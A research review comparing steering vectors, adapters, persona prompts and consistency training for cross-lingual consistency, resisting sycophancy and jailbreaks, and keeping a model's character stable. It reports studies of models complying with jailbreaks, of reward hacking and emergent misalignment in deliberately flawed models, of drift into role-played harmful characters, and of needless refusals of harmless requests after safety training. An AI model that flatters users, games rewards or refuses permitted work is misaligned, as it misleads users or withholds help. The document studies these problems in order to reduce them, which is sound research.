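| Target and version | Unmodified | Persona prompt | Steering | Adapter, same pairs | Adapter, customs |
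|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian v0 | 0.853 | 0.790 | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Bulgarian v1 | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.522 |
| Bulgarian v2 | 0.484 | 0.394 | 0.473 | 0.479 | 0.458 |
| German v0 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.644 |
| German v1 | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 | 0.439 |
| German v2 | 0.479 | 0.438 | 0.421 | 0.412 | 0.443 |
| Spanish v0 | 0.778 | 0.684 | 0.686 | 0.691 | 0.747 |
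| Spanish v1 | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 | 0.428 |
| Spanish v2 | 0.423 | 0.468 | 0.433 | 0.348 | 0.413 |
| Average | 0.597 | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.548 |

Steering and the adapter trained on the same pairs have the same average, with steering doing better in five rows and the adapter in four. The persona prompt's average is only 0.003 better, so the three methods performed about equally well on these questions. None of them came close to removing the disagreement. In the Bulgarian v1 row, for example, all three removed about a seventh of it.

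The tests were also very small, with about 8 test subjects per language for v0 and an average of 24.7 for v1 and v2. Manev's effect sizes for v1 are consistent with 29 subjects for Bulgarian and 22 for German, which leaves 23 for Spanish. They also suggest that steering brought 21.5 of the 29 Bulgarian subjects closer to the target and prompting only 19.5 (counting ties as half), although prompting has the lower average distance. No method had a statistically significant result for Spanish.

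Some of the improvement over the unmodified model may be due to chance. Manev picked these subjects because their sampled answers differed between languages, and small samples sometimes differ by luck. A fresh English sample from the unmodified model would therefore tend to be closer to the target. If the "unmodified" column reuses the original samples, every intervention's improvement includes this effect. Running the unmodified model a second time would show how large the effect is. The effect shouldn't favour one intervention over another.

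Steering and the adapter used the same pairs, which makes this a closer comparison than most, but steering got the best of 720 settings while the adapter had one fixed training recipe. On Llama 2, Yin and colleagues found that trained vectors did far better than averaged ones when both used labels for right and wrong answers. The tie on Gemma may therefore mean that DPO, with so few pairs and no tuning, didn't learn as much from the data as it could have.

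The chosen layers also suggest that the vectors worked by making certain words more likely. All six v1 and v2 vectors worked best at layer 40 or later, and both Spanish ones at layer 47, the very end of the model. Hardly any computation remains after that point, so a constant vector acts much like a fixed bonus for those words. This could make "France" more likely than "Russia" without otherwise changing how the model treats the question.

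### Ordinary facts and everyday customs

The differences between the methods are much clearer in two further tests. One used ordinary facts that had needed no correction. The other used 50 questions in English per target language about everyday customs. Each question had one option typical of the target country and one typical of English-speaking countries.

| Method | Change in distance on ordinary facts | Chose the target country's custom |
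|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | | 32.7% |
| Persona prompt | −0.0030 | 86.0% |
| Steering | +0.0181 | 33.3% |
| Adapter, same pairs | +0.0017 | 32.7% |
| Adapter, customs | +0.0009 | trained on these questions |

On ordinary facts, steering worsened results by about ten times as much, on average, as the adapter trained on the same pairs. The Bulgarian v0 vector, at the higher of the two randomness settings, made results worse for 182 subjects and better for 36. The Spanish v0 vector made them worse for 234 and better for 58. Manev's effect sizes imply that each test had roughly 800 subjects, so results got worse for about a quarter of them.

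These counts come from the v0 vectors, which were based on the fewest subjects. The study gives no such counts for the Bulgarian v1 vector, which used a different layer and nearly matched the adapter on the disputed facts. "Worse" here means further from the target language's answers, so a worse answer may still be true. Counting correct answers before and after steering would be a better way to judge the damage.

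The adapters may have changed more answers than their averages suggest. For steering, the average change in distance and the average absolute change are both 0.0181. These would almost certainly differ if the absolute values had been taken for each subject, because some subjects improved. Manev therefore probably averaged over the subjects in each test before taking absolute values, which lets gains and losses cancel. The adapters' average absolute changes of 0.0019 and 0.0015 could be small despite a fair number of changes in both directions.

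One of the questions about customs is what to do with empty plastic bottles. The German option is to return them to the shop for the deposit, and the other is to put them in the recycling bin at home. Steering changed the share of target-country answers by the equivalent of one question in 150, and the adapter didn't change it at all.

This test suits the persona prompt because the prompt names the country. When a model is told to answer as a typical German, the bottle question becomes a question about Germany. The vector and the adapter came from facts about particular people and places, so there was little reason to expect them to change answers about recycling. Training on the customs did carry over to the disputed facts, where the second adapter reduced the distance in all nine rows.

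A different kind of vector does carry over to new tasks. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) made vectors by subtracting the activations for a question from the activations for the same question preceded by a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They tested these vectors on Gemma 2 9B, mostly with questions that had one American and one local answer. A vector made from questions about first names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 42.6% to 66.7%. On a set of broader cultural questions, the share rose only from 75.2% to 76.9%.

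Putting the sentence in the prompt worked even better, with 100% on cities and 86.0% on the broader set. But it also made short stories more alike and more stereotyped, a disadvantage that multiple-choice scores don't capture. Steered stories stayed nearly as varied as ordinary ones. So the failure of Manev's vectors on customs may have more to do with the contrast pairs than with steering itself.

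### Other models and another kind of adapter

Manev ran the interventions on a single model. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, compared similar methods on three other models. Their goal was different: a model should, for example, recommend the same writer to a British user whether the question is in English or Spanish. They asked each model questions about everyday culture in eight languages and used its most common answer as the preferred one for DPO. When the model answered differently in a language, that answer became the rejected one. This method does not require knowing the correct answers or choosing a target language.

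They measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of language pairs that agree and P_e the share that would agree by chance. If 70% agree and chance would give 25%, κ is 0.60. Each unusable answer counts as a category of its own, so a model can't appear consistent by failing in the same way everywhere. The table gives κ over all eight languages, with the steering and persona results averaged over eight nationalities.

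| Model | Unmodified | Steering | Persona prompt | Adapter | Adapter and persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.409 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.484 | 0.473 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.664 |

Steering had almost no effect, even though the steering vectors came from prompts with and without a persona, much like those of Veselovsky and colleagues. The adapter had the largest effect, probably because its training directly rewarded agreement between all eight languages. Manev's adapter, by contrast, had to learn from a small set of facts to answer like speakers of one other language.

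A model could agree across languages by giving everyone the American answer, regardless of the user's background, so Resck and colleagues also checked how often the answer matched the stated nationality. With a persona prompt, the three models matched it in 42.4%, 49.9% and 58.4% of cases, but with steering only in 28.6% to 31.5%. Adding the adapter to the persona prompt made little difference for Qwen and Gemma but lowered Llama's score to 43.1%. Llama also lost 7.8 points on a test of cultural knowledge about the countries in the training data. A softer version of the adapter's training recovered most of both losses.

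Copying activations from one prompt to another has given mixed results. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced the name with its Arabic or Tamil equivalent. They then copied some of the feed-forward activations from the all-English sentence into the mixed one. This made the predictions for the two sentences more alike in Llama 3.2 1B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Among models with an encoder, it helped the larger ones. They suspect that the copying has side effects, because a single neuron often has several functions.

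A developer who has the English sentence can instead put the English name in the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this with facts from KLAR in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) and found that models gave the correct answer more often and in more languages at once.

### Which language should move

Manev's experiments changed only the English answers, using a separate intervention for each target language. The German intervention makes Gemma answer English questions slightly more as it would in German, but it may move those answers further from the Spanish or Bulgarian ones. Because Gemma's answers in these three languages also differ from one another, one set of English answers can't match them all. The result is consistency between two languages at most, and is more accurately called a shift towards a chosen language. An English speaker in Ireland also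 has no obvious reason to want the answers Gemma gives in German.

Training can instead bring two languages towards each other. Liu, Qi and colleagues developed direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which needs translated questions but no correct answers. For an English and a Spanish prompt, the ideal result is

new P(answer | English) ∝ P(answer | English) × P(answer | Spanish)^β₁,

and the same for Spanish with the languages exchanged and a weight β₂ = 1/β₁. Suppose the English prompt gives Russia 80% and France 20%, and the Spanish prompt the reverse. With β₁ = 1, both languages end up with an even split. With β₁ = 0.1, English stays at 78% for Russia and Spanish moves to almost 100%. The two then favour the same answer, though not with the same certainty.

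On Gemma 3 12B, DCO, which trains on agreement alone, raised consistency by 6.5 points, as much as DPO trained on correct answers did. Using DCO after DPO raised consistency by 10.2 points in total.

When one language is much weaker, it matters a great deal which one is pulled towards the other. In a test with English and Swahili on general knowledge questions, pulling Swahili towards English raised Swahili accuracy by 4.24 points and left English about the same. Pulling English towards Swahili lowered English accuracy by 11.74 points and raised Swahili accuracy by 0.18. Equal weights raised Swahili accuracy by 2.29 points but lowered English accuracy by 4.80. Consistency rose by 7 to 10 points in all three cases, so the consistency score alone would not have shown that English accuracy fell in two of them.

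For some questions, the answer should depend on the language. Han and colleagues give the example of someone asking for the emergency number without naming a country, where the language is the only clue to their location. The researchers tested three training methods and one steering method on the base version of Gemma 3 12B in six languages. All four raised the average score on general knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but lowered it on questions about local culture. The DPO-style method gained 1.9 points on general knowledge and lost 3.4 on local culture.

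Steering recovered some of the loss. Adding a vector for local context to a model trained on translated instructions raised its local culture score from 46.9% to 48.1% and lowered its general knowledge score by only 0.14 points. Han and colleagues balanced the two better by steering towards English at layer 20 and towards the local culture at layer 28. But the models with the strongest alignment training responded less to this steering, which suggests that training had removed some local knowledge that steering could not restore.

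## Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

A user's wrong guess at the answer usually isn't a useful clue to what they need, though the language of their question can be. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it goes along with such a guess when it would have answered correctly without it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat this as a failure of consistency and train the model to ignore the guess as an irrelevant cue. They do the same for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

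This kind of training changes the model's weights but needs no correct answers, because the target is the model's own behaviour without the cue. It is therefore a better guide than the Llama 2 comparison to what changing the weights can achieve without correct answers. It worked well in the first experiments. Later studies differ on which version works best, and one found that the training can strengthen a flaw the model already has.

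### Matching the answer or the activations

Both versions use pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a plain question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and the wrapped prompt adds a cue to that question, such as "I think it's Sydney".

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, is supervised fine-tuning with an unusual source of answers. The model first answers the clean prompt, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer y to the wrapped prompt:

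BCT loss = −log π(y | wrapped prompt).

If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 30% after the cue, the loss is 1.20. It falls to 0.11 once training has raised the probability to 90%. BCT doesn't require a known correct answer because it uses the model's answer to the clean prompt as the target, so if that answer is "Sydney", BCT trains the model to say "Sydney" after the cue as well.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues developed, has no target text. It compares hidden states:

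ACT loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h is the state in the model under training and h₀ the state in the original model, which stays fixed. If the clean state is (1, 2) and the wrapped state is (1.6, 1.2), the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. ACT therefore has most to work with when the cue comes early, since a cue at the very end leaves the states before it unchanged.

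The idea for ACT comes from activation patching, an interpretability technique that copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, as Liu and Chu did with paraphrases. In a pilot test on the small model Gemma 2 2B, copying the clean prompt's states into the wrapped prompt at every layer made the model avoid the suggested wrong answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying them at only one layer gave 65%. The 86% is probably close to the maximum, because the model gets only 61% of the plain questions right. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would choose any given one about 13% of the time without a suggestion, and so avoid it about 87% of the time.

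Patching needs the clean prompt every time, but ACT trains the weights so that the model produces similar states from the wrapped prompt alone. Like steering, ACT specifies what the activations should be, but like supervised fine-tuning, it changes the weights. The correction can therefore differ from prompt to prompt, unlike a constant steering vector, and it adds no computation when the model runs. The disadvantage is that ACT can't be turned off by setting a strength α to zero, as steering can.

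### Resisting a wrong suggestion

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Flash's reasoning mode switched off. They changed only the weights in the attention blocks. The training prompts combined multiple-choice questions from three datasets with a user's preference for a wrong option. The test prompts did the same with questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark.

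They compared BCT and ACT with two other training methods. The first was DPO, the method used for Manev's adapter, with the model's reply to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its reply to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. The second was supervised fine-tuning on "stale" answers, which the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, with its accuracy on plain MMLU questions in brackets.

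| Model | Untrained | SFT, stale answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 61.8 (52.8) | 72.0 (60.9) | 64.0 (58.6) | 61.7 (61.6) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 70.3 (77.3) | 71.9 (77.2) | 82.4 (77.7) | 80.0 (78.7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 64.0 (65.3) | 66.1 (65.3) | 73.3 (66.5) | 74.0 (66.0) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 73.0 (79.7) | 72.5 (82.9) | 80.1 (83.3) | 79.5 (82.3) |
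| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 81.4 (66.4) | 73.0 (89.6) | 86.7 (87.8) | 89.2 (89.1) |

ACT and BCT did about equally well, with average gains of 10.3 and 9.8 points. ACT lowered MMLU accuracy by about 2.5 points on both Gemma 2 2B and Flash, whereas BCT lowered it only on Flash, by 1.2 points. These results don't support the paper's claim that ACT tended to have milder side effects on MMLU.

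ACT also performed well below the patching it imitates. On Gemma 2 2B it reached 64%, closing about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the patched one. This may be partly because ACT matches only the shared ending of the prompts. Training only the second half of the layers gave 60%, so training the earlier layers also helped.

The results of supervised fine-tuning depend heavily on the target answers. Training Flash on stale answers cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic. This is an extreme case, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which generated those answers, was far weaker than Flash. BCT avoids the problem because the current model generates the answers. If a developer changes how the model should respond to clean prompts, the next round of training data will automatically reflect the change.

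### Harmful requests and harmless ones

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped version, so every target was a refusal. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from the ClearHarm test set. The figures in brackets are the percentages of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests that each model answered. This time the stale answers came from the previous generation of Gemma or Gemini, and Gemma 2 had no such baseline.

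| Model | Untrained | SFT, stale answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 (95.2) | | 2.2 (88.6) | 16.9 (93.3) | 2.1 (92.2) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 (93.3) | | 1.8 (88.5) | 13.5 (95.2) | 3.5 (90.5) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 (98.1) | 3.9 (81.9) | 20.8 (91.4) | 72.4 (100.0) | 33.7 (92.4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 (97.1) | 6.1 (69.9) | 5.6 (76.2) | 56.3 (100.0) | 11.0 (89.4) |
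| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 (98.1) | 11.2 (87.5) | 3.5 (63.8) | 52.2 (95.2) | 2.9 (73.1) |

BCT was much more effective than ACT on every model. ACT did reasonably well on Gemma 2 but left Gemma 3 and Flash complying with more than half of the harmful requests.

BCT had a strong result on Flash, but it also made the model answer fewer harmless requests. The trained model answered only 73.1% of them, down from 98.1%, and its score on XSTest, a second set of harmless requests, fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. The two sets contain about 190 requests in all, and every one looks harmful, so the drop in everyday use would be much smaller. ACT caused almost no drop on the Gemma models. On Flash, it lowered the XSTest score by eight points, a difference of only seven questions.

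Some of BCT's needless refusals result from how the researchers chose the final settings. They picked the run that best balanced safety and helpfulness on separate validation data. Other BCT runs had fewer needless refusals but were somewhat less safe. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help, but they didn't test this.

Slightly old data did much less damage than very old data. The newer Flash, when trained on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, complied with more harmful requests than after BCT but also answered more of the harmless ones. Its MMLU accuracy was 84.9%, against 85.4% after BCT. If these figures are comparable with the untrained model's 90.3%, both kinds of jailbreak training lowered Flash's MMLU accuracy by about five points. BCT caused no such drop in the two Gemma 3 models.

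BCT and ACT seem to solve the problem in different ways. When Gemma 3 4B was trained against sycophancy, BCT increased the distance between the clean and wrapped states, while ACT barely lowered BCT's loss. Yet both made the model about equally resistant. A model can therefore learn to ignore a cue without its hidden states moving closer together, as Liu and Chu's bound allows. Training Flash with both losses gave about the same results as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT overall because it simplifies training.

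### Matching attention patterns and feed-forward activations

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, got almost the opposite result on sycophancy. They added two methods that match other parts of the network. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how each attention head distributes its attention over the tokens, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance defined earlier). MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares activations inside the feed-forward networks and has the loss

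1 − cos(wrapped activation, clean activation),

averaged over layers and shared tokens. In both methods the feed-forward weights stay frozen, and a LoRA adapter changes only the attention weights. With MLPCT, the heads have to learn to pass on information in such a way that the frozen networks respond as they would without the cue.

The effect of a suggestion is the share of questions on which the model chose the suggested wrong option, minus the share on which it chose that option without a suggestion. The subtraction removes errors the model would have made anyway. The table shows how much of the effect remained after training, averaged over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The last column shows how often the models agreed with users' opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

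| Method | What it matches | Effect left, held-out questions | Effect left, MMLU | Agreement with opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | Output text | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| ACT | Hidden states | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLPCT | Feed-forward activations | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| AttCT | Attention patterns | 2% | 9% | 84% |

The activation-level methods almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer, while BCT hardly reduced it. BCT may have learned too little in this experiment. Gautam and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ to compare variants of their new methods, and they may have used the same rate for BCT. In another experiment, they trained BCT for three epochs at a rate nearly 70 times as high, and it removed the unwanted behaviour completely. Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method.

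The near-zero effects also suggest that ACT taught the models to ignore suggestions rather than avoid the suggested answers. Every suggestion in these tests is wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by never choosing the suggested option. That strategy would make the effect clearly negative, at about −0.09 for Gemma 3 27B on MMLU if its errors are evenly spread, but the measured effect was −0.008.

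Training with the three activation-level methods almost stopped the models from following suggested answers, but under all three, the models still agreed with users' opinions far more than 50% of the time. BCT brought average agreement down to 78%, mainly because Gemma 3 27B fell from 92 to 46%. The average for the other four models fell only from 90 to 87.5%.

BCT didn't reduce jailbreaks in this study either. Models complied with an average of 35% of ClearHarm requests before training and 36% after. AttCT lowered the average to 27%, but Qwen3 4B's compliance rose from 6% to 27%.

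The activation-level methods failed when the problem built up over a whole conversation. Gemma 3 27B starts to sound distressed when a user rejects every answer. After 20 rejections, 62% of its replies to everyday requests scored as highly distressed. BCT reduced this to zero, but ACT, AttCT and MLPCT raised it to 85–90%. The clean prompt contains only the original question, so most tokens in the long conversation have no clean counterpart to match. BCT doesn't need these counterparts because it trains directly on a calm reply. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend activation-level training for short cues added to a prompt, and BCT for behaviour that develops over a whole response or conversation.

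It is unclear how the training against distress affected jailbreaks, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other. The main text says that BCT raised compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%, and warns of harmful transfer. The appendix gives the same figures as refusal rates, which would make the change a large improvement.

### A shared correction

To see what the training had changed inside Gemma 3 4B, Gautam and colleagues ran the original and trained models on the same 300 prompts and averaged the difference between their activations at the last token. The result has the same form as a steering vector. At layer 13, the vectors for ACT, AttCT and MLPCT pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.75 for the attention output and 0.79 for the feed-forward output. The BCT vector was almost at right angles to them at that layer and pointed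 partly the opposite way in a deeper one. Ordinary instruction training, used as a control, didn't produce the shared direction.

Adding the vector from one activation-level method to the original model also caused later shifts similar to those caused by the other two methods. The three methods therefore seem to learn much the same correction, although each supervises a different part of the network.

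The contrast with BCT is less convincing. BCT hadn't worked on this model. The effect of a suggestion on MMLU was 0.520 before training and 0.524 after. If the comparison used the same trained model, BCT's different direction may only reflect unsuccessful training. The loss curves of Irpan and colleagues are better evidence of a real difference, because both methods worked on Gemma 3 4B in their experiments.

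Gautam and colleagues also copied a single hidden state at layer 26 from the ACT model into the original model. This corrected 78% of the answers on prompts that only the ACT model had got right. They conclude that the correction is concentrated enough for a single targeted change to reproduce most of its effect. But copying a state from such a late layer partly copies the answer itself, as in Liu and Chu's replacement test. Counting how many answers are corrected by adding the average vector instead would show how far ordinary steering could replace the training.

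### When the model's own behaviour is the flaw

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They created 108 deliberately flawed models by fine-tuning seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. These were ACT, BCT and five methods in which a model produces its own training answers, for example by revising a draft or choosing the answer it is most confident in.

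The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the flaw appeared after ACT and BCT. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, and emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

| Flaw | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
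| Reliance on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT and BCT both strongly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy on average. ACT lowered sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs and BCT in 7 of 20, and the BCT result could easily be due to chance. The five other methods also raised sycophancy more often than they lowered it.

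Africa and Mani attribute the conflict between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to how the models behaved before training. The Gemma and Gemini models usually gave sound answers to clean prompts, so the training reinforced sound answers. The flawed models were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to clean prompts.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't obviously fit the example in the paper. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt has a user claim that it is 14. The clean prompt contains no claim to agree with, so the explanation works only if the flawed models praised or confirmed something even when the user had suggested nothing. They could have done so, because they were trained only on examples in which the assistant confirms a user's correct answer. Publishing a sample of the replies to clean prompts would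 show whether they did.

ACT's increase may also have another cause. Africa and Mani describe ACT as comparing the states at all token positions of the prompt, but the two prompts in the example share hardly any wording, so ACT would often compare the states of unrelated words. Irpan and colleagues had limited ACT to the shared ending because training on all positions went wrong.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic flaws and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When they compared the replies of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts, the replies differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits their suggestion, but two flaws are limited evidence for a general rule.

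A control experiment shows that training on a model's own answers isn't harmful in itself. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned the flawed models on a single unselected answer to each prompt, sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas it rose by 7.8 points when they used answers that the model had revised. They therefore attribute the harm to how the other methods select or revise answers. The control can't explain the results for ACT and BCT, which work differently.

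The risk was much lower for models that were already instruction-tuned. In tests on Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned ones. A developer can limit the risk further by correcting sycophancy before the consistency training and repeating the safety tests afterwards. The tests matter even if the correction seems to have worked, because other behaviour can change too. On StrongREJECT, which scores compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, the flawed models averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 after it, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

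### Ignoring a guess without ignoring evidence

Training a model to ignore a user's opinion makes sense when the opinion is only a guess, but the user may also have good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is an excess of a useful ability to revise answers in light of new information. They added false claims to questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly, and varied who made the claim. The models followed an expert or a textbook far more often than the user. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference, which counts against the idea that they agree mainly to please the user.

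Models that resisted users' suggestions also tended to resist evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus 5 adopted it in 27% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 98%. For half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 also missed many useful corrections.

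Steering doesn't avoid this problem. Shapira and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition and system prompts that warn against deferring to the user on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The more an intervention reduced agreement with the user, the less the models relied on reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.90. This figure combines the prompts and the steering, so it doesn't show which of them better balances reducing agreement with the user against keeping the use of reliable sources.

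Shapira and colleagues used examples of sycophancy to find 1,000 weights in each of the two models, about one in ten million, and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy on new questions and new kinds of pressure more reliably than steering vectors did, and left general abilities largely intact. But it had the same side effect, as the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the weights it found were the same. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

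BCT and ACT could easily have this side effect too. In the experiments of Irpan and colleagues, the suggested answer was always wrong, and one of their example prompts attributes it to a maths expert. Training on such pairs may teach a model to disregard experts along with mistaken users. MMLU accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because it is measured on questions without suggestions. A better test would be to take questions that the model gets wrong, add the correct answer from a reliable source, and compare how often the model accepts it before and after training.

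## Keeping a model's character stable over a conversation

A chatbot whose character changes over a long conversation may start to flatter the user, claim to be conscious or encourage a delusion. An intervention has to prevent this over many turns without making good replies worse. Researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators have looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to its character. Some newer methods change an activation only when it has moved too far along such a direction. They seem to do less damage than adding a constant vector, but the main studies don't compare them with fine-tuning.

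### Extracting a direction for a trait

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Their procedure needs only a description of the trait in words. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reused it for ten personality traits and set out the steps:

1. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions to a chatbot. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The model also writes 40 questions that should bring the trait out, and a scoring guide.
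2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers record its activations during each reply.
3. The persona vector is the average activation in replies that show the trait minus the average in replies that don't.
4. The researchers keep the vector from the layer where steering works best, and test it on the other half of the questions.

Contrastive activation addition works much like the persona vector method, but it takes its activations at a single answer letter. Persona vectors come from free-text replies, so they can capture how the model writes as well as which option it picks.

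Feng and colleagues added these vectors at different strengths (α) and had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies from 0 to 100. The score for nervousness was 13.0 without steering, 45.6 at α = 1 and 96.8 at α = 2. Steering had less effect on self-interest, which rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at α = 2. They attribute this smaller rise to the model's safety training.

### Steering while the model trains

A developer can suppress an unwanted trait by subtracting its persona vector while the model runs. Preventative steering instead adds that vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

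Suppose a model starts at 2 along the sycophancy direction and must reach 10 to fit a set of sycophantic examples. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the missing 8. If a vector added during training supplies 5, the weight changes need to supply only 3, and the model is left at 5 instead of 10 when the vector is removed.

The argument for preventative steering is that it preserves general ability. Chen and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fall as steering at inference time gets stronger (cited in Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025, *Open Character Training*). A follow-up by Chen and Andy Arditi recommended preventative steering because it kept MMLU accuracy intact. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked this on three models, which they fine-tuned on examples of sycophancy or hallucination.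 Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored 89 to 100% for the trait. The table shows the trait scores at the highest steering strength and the range of MMLU accuracy across all strengths and both traits.

| Model | Sycophancy left (%) | Hallucination left (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 69.6–70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 58.0–62.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 74.7–76.2 |

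For a given model and trait, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, so the wider range for Llama must come partly from differences between the two sets of training data. Preventative steering reduced general ability only slightly, but it left most of the trait in place in five of the six cases.

Subtracting the vector at inference time brought both traits below 6% on all three models. The text stayed coherent except when Tang and colleagues steered Llama against hallucination, which lowered coherence to 40%. But they applied inference-time steering to the original models, which started at only 4 to 34% for the traits, and they measured MMLU only for preventative steering, so their results don't show which method preserves more ability for the same reduction in a trait.

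Fine-tuning on the hallucination data apparently made the models much more likely to help with harmful requests, a side effect that MMLU would have missed. Preventative steering with the hallucination vector reversed most of this. On Qwen2.5 14B, the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench test set fell from 91.2% to 6.3%, while hallucination fell only to 70.0%, so the vector affected refusals more than the trait it was made for. The changes were smaller with the sycophancy vector, and on every model at least two safety tests showed changes in opposite directions.

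### Measuring drift from the assistant character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a single direction that separates a model's default character from all the others it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer 240 questions as each of them. For every character they averaged the activations over the replies. The assistant axis is

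v = (average activation in the default character) − (average over the role-played characters).

The projection of an activation h onto this axis, written ⟨h, v⟩, gives the model's position. A high value means the model is close to its default character.

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. They averaged the activations over each reply and projected the average onto the axis. All three models stayed near the default character when helping with code, and mostly when helping with writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

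A model's drift from its default character seems to depend more on the latest message than on the conversation's history. The content of a user's message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. A model may therefore move away from its default character simply because the messages get more emotional, and return when they become practical. Lu and colleagues saw Qwen return this way after it had agreed to play a broker of insider information. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its position was back in the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

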